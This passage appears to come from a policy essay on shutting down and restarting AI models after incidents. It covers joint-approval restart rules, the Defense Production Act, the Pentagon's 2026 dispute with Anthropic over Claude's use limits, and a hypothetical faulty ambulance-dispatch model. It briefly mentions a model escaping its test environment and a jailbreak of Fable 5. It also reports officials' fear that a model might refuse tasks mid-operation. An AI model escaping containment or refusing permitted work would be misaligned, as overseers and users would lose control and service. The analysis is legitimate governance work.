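Hosted AI models are easier to recall than medical products. Open-weight models are more like Allergan's breast implants, because a recall can stop further distribution but may not remove copies already in use. Allergan's recall removed unsold stock, but the FDA did not recommend removing implants from patients without symptoms.

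### Features of the responses that worked

None of these arrangements prevented the initial harm, and four well-known cases are not a representative sample. Still, some responses worked well once they began. California closed SVB within two days, China grounded the 737 MAX a day after the second crash, and Allergan recalled its implants the day the FDA asked. At Macondo, the response worked only after officials brought in enough expertise.

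The legal power to act was in place before each of these incidents. In most of them, officials could act on a serious risk without waiting for proof of its cause. California had the clearest evidence, because SVB had run out of cash, but California did not have to wait for the bank's capital ratios to fall. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let officials order a shutdown only after an incident had occurred.

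Officials also had information from sources other than the company's managers. The FDA had reports of cancer cases, and at Macondo the government eventually had its own scientists. Amazon's warning gave officials similar outside information about Fable 5. Such information is most useful when the people who have it can reach the official who decides, which the scientists on the 18th floor initially could not.

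The company usually did most of the practical work. BP built the cap and Allergan withdrew its implants, which was sensible because they knew their products and had the staff. Banks are the main exception, since a receiver replaces the managers, which takes a lot of preparation, as the FDIC found in 2023. For most hosted AI models, these cases favour a government order that the developer carries out, with officials able to check the result.

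These successes depended less on fixed numbers and deadlines than one might expect from laws that impose a duty to act. Oil-spill and device law require officials to act once they find a serious danger, but officials can delay that finding. Bank law limits this discretion by using capital ratios, but those ratios did not trigger action before Silicon Valley Bank failed. An AI law could combine the two approaches by requiring officials to respond to certain measurable events, such as a model's escape from its test environment, and allowing them to act on other serious dangers if they publish their reasons soon afterwards.

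## Restarting a model, and orders to keep one running

Existing law rarely settles who may restart a model after an incident. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without needing anyone's permission, while Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's consent to bring back Fable 5. It is just as unclear whether a government can forbid a developer to withdraw a model, for example because government staff or the public depend on it.

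### Who may restart a model

One possible rule would let either side stop a model but require both to agree before it restarts. The argument for this asymmetry has five steps:

1. During an incident, neither the developer nor the government knows for certain whether the model is safe.
2. Stopping a safe model usually does less harm than restarting a dangerous one.
3. A wrongful stop is also easier to reverse. The developer can switch the model back on, but nobody can bring back the dead or recall copies that have escaped.
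4. When the evidence is unclear, the rules should therefore favour keeping the model off.
5. Letting either side stop the model, and requiring both to approve a restart, has that effect.

The second step can fail for a model that people's lives depend on, as in the hospital example.

If the company and the government must both approve a restart, a dangerous model is less likely to return, but a safe one is more likely to stay offline. Suppose each wrongly approves a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one 20 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Requiring both approvals instead of one then lowers the chance that a dangerous model returns from 20 to 4 percent, but raises the chance that a safe one stays offline from 20 to 36 percent.

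Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous model restarts, c the daily cost of keeping a safe model offline, and t the number of days a wrongful refusal lasts. If both sides make each kind of mistake equally often, joint approval is better than leaving the decision to one of them when

pH > (1 − p)ct

With invented values of 20 percent for p, $1 billion for H and $10 million a day for c, joint approval is better as long as a wrongful refusal lasts less than 25 days. If it lasts longer, the cost of keeping safe models offline outweighs the harm prevented. The benefit also shrinks if officials rely on the developer's tests, because the two sides will then tend to make the same mistakes.

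Whoever can veto a restart can also use that power to bargain. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after making commitments that went well beyond fixing the jailbreak. A developer could likewise refuse to restart a model that the public needed until the government paid more or dropped a lawsuit.

A time limit would weaken the government's veto. Once the developer had repaired the fault and the model had passed an agreed test, officials might have seven days to object in writing. If they did not, the model could return. This is risky when the possible harm is catastrophic, because an overworked agency could let a dangerous model back by missing the deadline. In those cases, the model could stay offline after the deadline until a judge or an independent assessor settled the dispute.

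Restoring a model in stages limits the damage a mistake does to both sides. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 requests, a trial of 30,000 requests has about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. But a trial reveals only faults that ordinary use would expose. The trusted partners who regained Mythos 5 on 26 June had little reason to attack its safeguards, so their experience provided little evidence of how well Fable 5 would withstand people who did.

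Neither remedy helps if the developer refuses to run the model at all. The government would then need the power to order the company to keep supplying or running it.

### How the Defense Production Act works

In the United States, the most likely basis for such an order is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three remaining parts:

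- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.
- Title VII contains definitions and other general powers, including the power to set up voluntary agreements with industry.

Title I is the only part of the Defense Production Act that can force a company to supply something. Rozenshtein (2026) describes its two powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The first is the priority order, which makes a company fill the government's order before other customers' orders for a product it already sells. Officials use priority orders regularly, including for software. The second, the allocation power, is much broader. It lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever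 conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during Covid-19, but has otherwise barely used it since the 1950s.

Governments have used the Act for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Many of these uses involve money rather than compulsion. In October 2026, for example, Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. President Biden had earlier applied the Act to AI, but only to make developers report on their training and safety tests. The government has since rescinded his order.

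Most of the Act's powers are also temporary, and were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft of the stopgap funding bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved that date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). On 30 November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on what would follow.

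A House bill would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April. Under the bill, a president would have to cite one of these before using Title I on an AI company.

### What the Act could require of an AI company

The strength of the government's case depends on what it demands. The first three rows below follow Rozenshtein's analysis. The last row extends his analysis to a developer that wants to stop its model, a situation he does not discuss.

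| Demand | Government's best argument | Company's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Officials use priority orders routinely | Few grounds for refusing |
| Supply the model without the company's limits on use | The model is the same, and only the terms of sale change | The limits are part of the service, so this is a new product |
| Retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, and forcing a company to make it may violate free speech |
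| Keep running a model that the company wants to withdraw | The company already supplies this service | The company no longer offers the model, or cannot run it safely |

Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government in disputes over limits on use, but that forced retraining is harder to defend. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An order to keep a model running would therefore be stronger if it arrived before the developer withdrew the model. Officials might also want the developer to repair a faulty model, and an order to do that would start to resemble forced retraining.

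As with export controls, the risk of criminal penalties would probably lead a company to obey first and go to court afterwards. Officials may only need to threaten to use the law. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, who wrote that "the availability of potential authority" can sometimes be enough to produce a result.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

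The Pentagon made such a threat in February 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic over the terms on which the military could use its Claude models. There had been no incident, and neither side was trying to withdraw a dangerous model.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on access to it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it then dropped all but two of its restrictions. The contract still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

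In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept by 27 February. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it did not. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act by then.

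Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It relied on two procurement laws, and the courts have disagreed about whether those laws allowed this.

| | Military procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
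|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She found that officials had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond and had not considered milder measures, which Congress required them to do (*anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*). Her accompanying order (Lin, 2026) did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means. In August she ruled that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary engaged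 in sabotage.

The appeals court in Washington, interpreting a broader law, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would violate its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to give the required notice because it considered the error harmless (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

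Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued that the full court would probably grant one, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

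The Pentagon tried to override Anthropic's limits but did not succeed. It never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to drop its limits on use. Officials instead excluded a supplier that refused their terms, which the September ruling allows for now. The government was also the side that wanted to stop using the model, so the dispute is not an example of a company being ordered to keep a model running. Rozenshtein points out that the two threats are hard to justify together, because the government would have to argue that a company is a security risk and also that its product is essential to national defence.

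The appeals court's reasoning could still affect how the government treats a developer's right to stop a model. If officials can exclude a model because it might refuse a task during an operation, they may have the same worry about a model that its developer could switch off. An agency might then insist on running its own copy, which the developer couldn't stop even if it found a dangerous fault.

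### A faulty model that ambulances depend on

In a hypothetical case, sixty ambulance services use a model to take down emergency calls and choose which ambulance to send. Its developer discovers that when callers correct an address, the model sometimes keeps the first one. The fault causes about two deaths a day.

Without the model, the services would have too few call handlers, and slower responses would cause six extra deaths a day. Bringing in enough staff takes three days, and repairing the model takes ten. In the meantime, staff could read every address back to the caller. This would prevent 90 percent of the deaths caused by the fault but slow calls enough to cause 0.3 deaths a day, leaving a total of 0.5 deaths a day.

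| Option | Expected deaths | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model immediately | 18 over three days | The developer, with the consent of the ambulance regulator |
| Withdraw it from a third of the services at the end of each day, as staff arrive | 4 over three days | The regulator, which can find out where staff are available |
| Keep it running with addresses read back until the repair is ready | 5 over ten days | The developer at first, then the regulator if the developer wants to stop |

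Combining the second and third options is better than using either alone. If staff read addresses back from the first day and a third of the services stop using the model at the end of each day, the expected number of deaths falls to one. As in the hospital example, the developer should be free to warn the services immediately, while the regulator sets the timetable for withdrawal.

The developer might still withdraw the model at once for fear of lawsuits, since families might find it harder to sue over an ambulance that came late because a call centre was short of staff than over harm caused by the model. A government's case for ordering the developer to keep the model running is strongest in this situation. The order should cover only the ambulance services, so that the developer can switch the model off for everyone else. It should last no longer than the three days needed to bring in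 staff, and the government should accept liability for harm that results from keeping the model on.

Immediate withdrawal would, however, save more lives than a staged one if reading addresses back turned out not to help and the fault caused more than nine deaths a day. The developer may be the first to learn that the fault is much worse than it appeared, so it should be able to demand a new decision within an hour and withdraw the model if the regulator does not reply.

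After the repair, the services would have enough staff to manage without the model, so a few more days offline would do little harm. The asymmetry argument would then apply again, and both the developer and the regulator should have to approve the restart, which should begin with a few services.

Contracts could settle much of this before an emergency. Ambulance services could require a developer to give three days' notice before withdrawing a model, unless a fault in the model would kill more people than the withdrawal. A developer that had agreed to this would have less reason to fight an order to keep the model running, and officials might not need to issue one.
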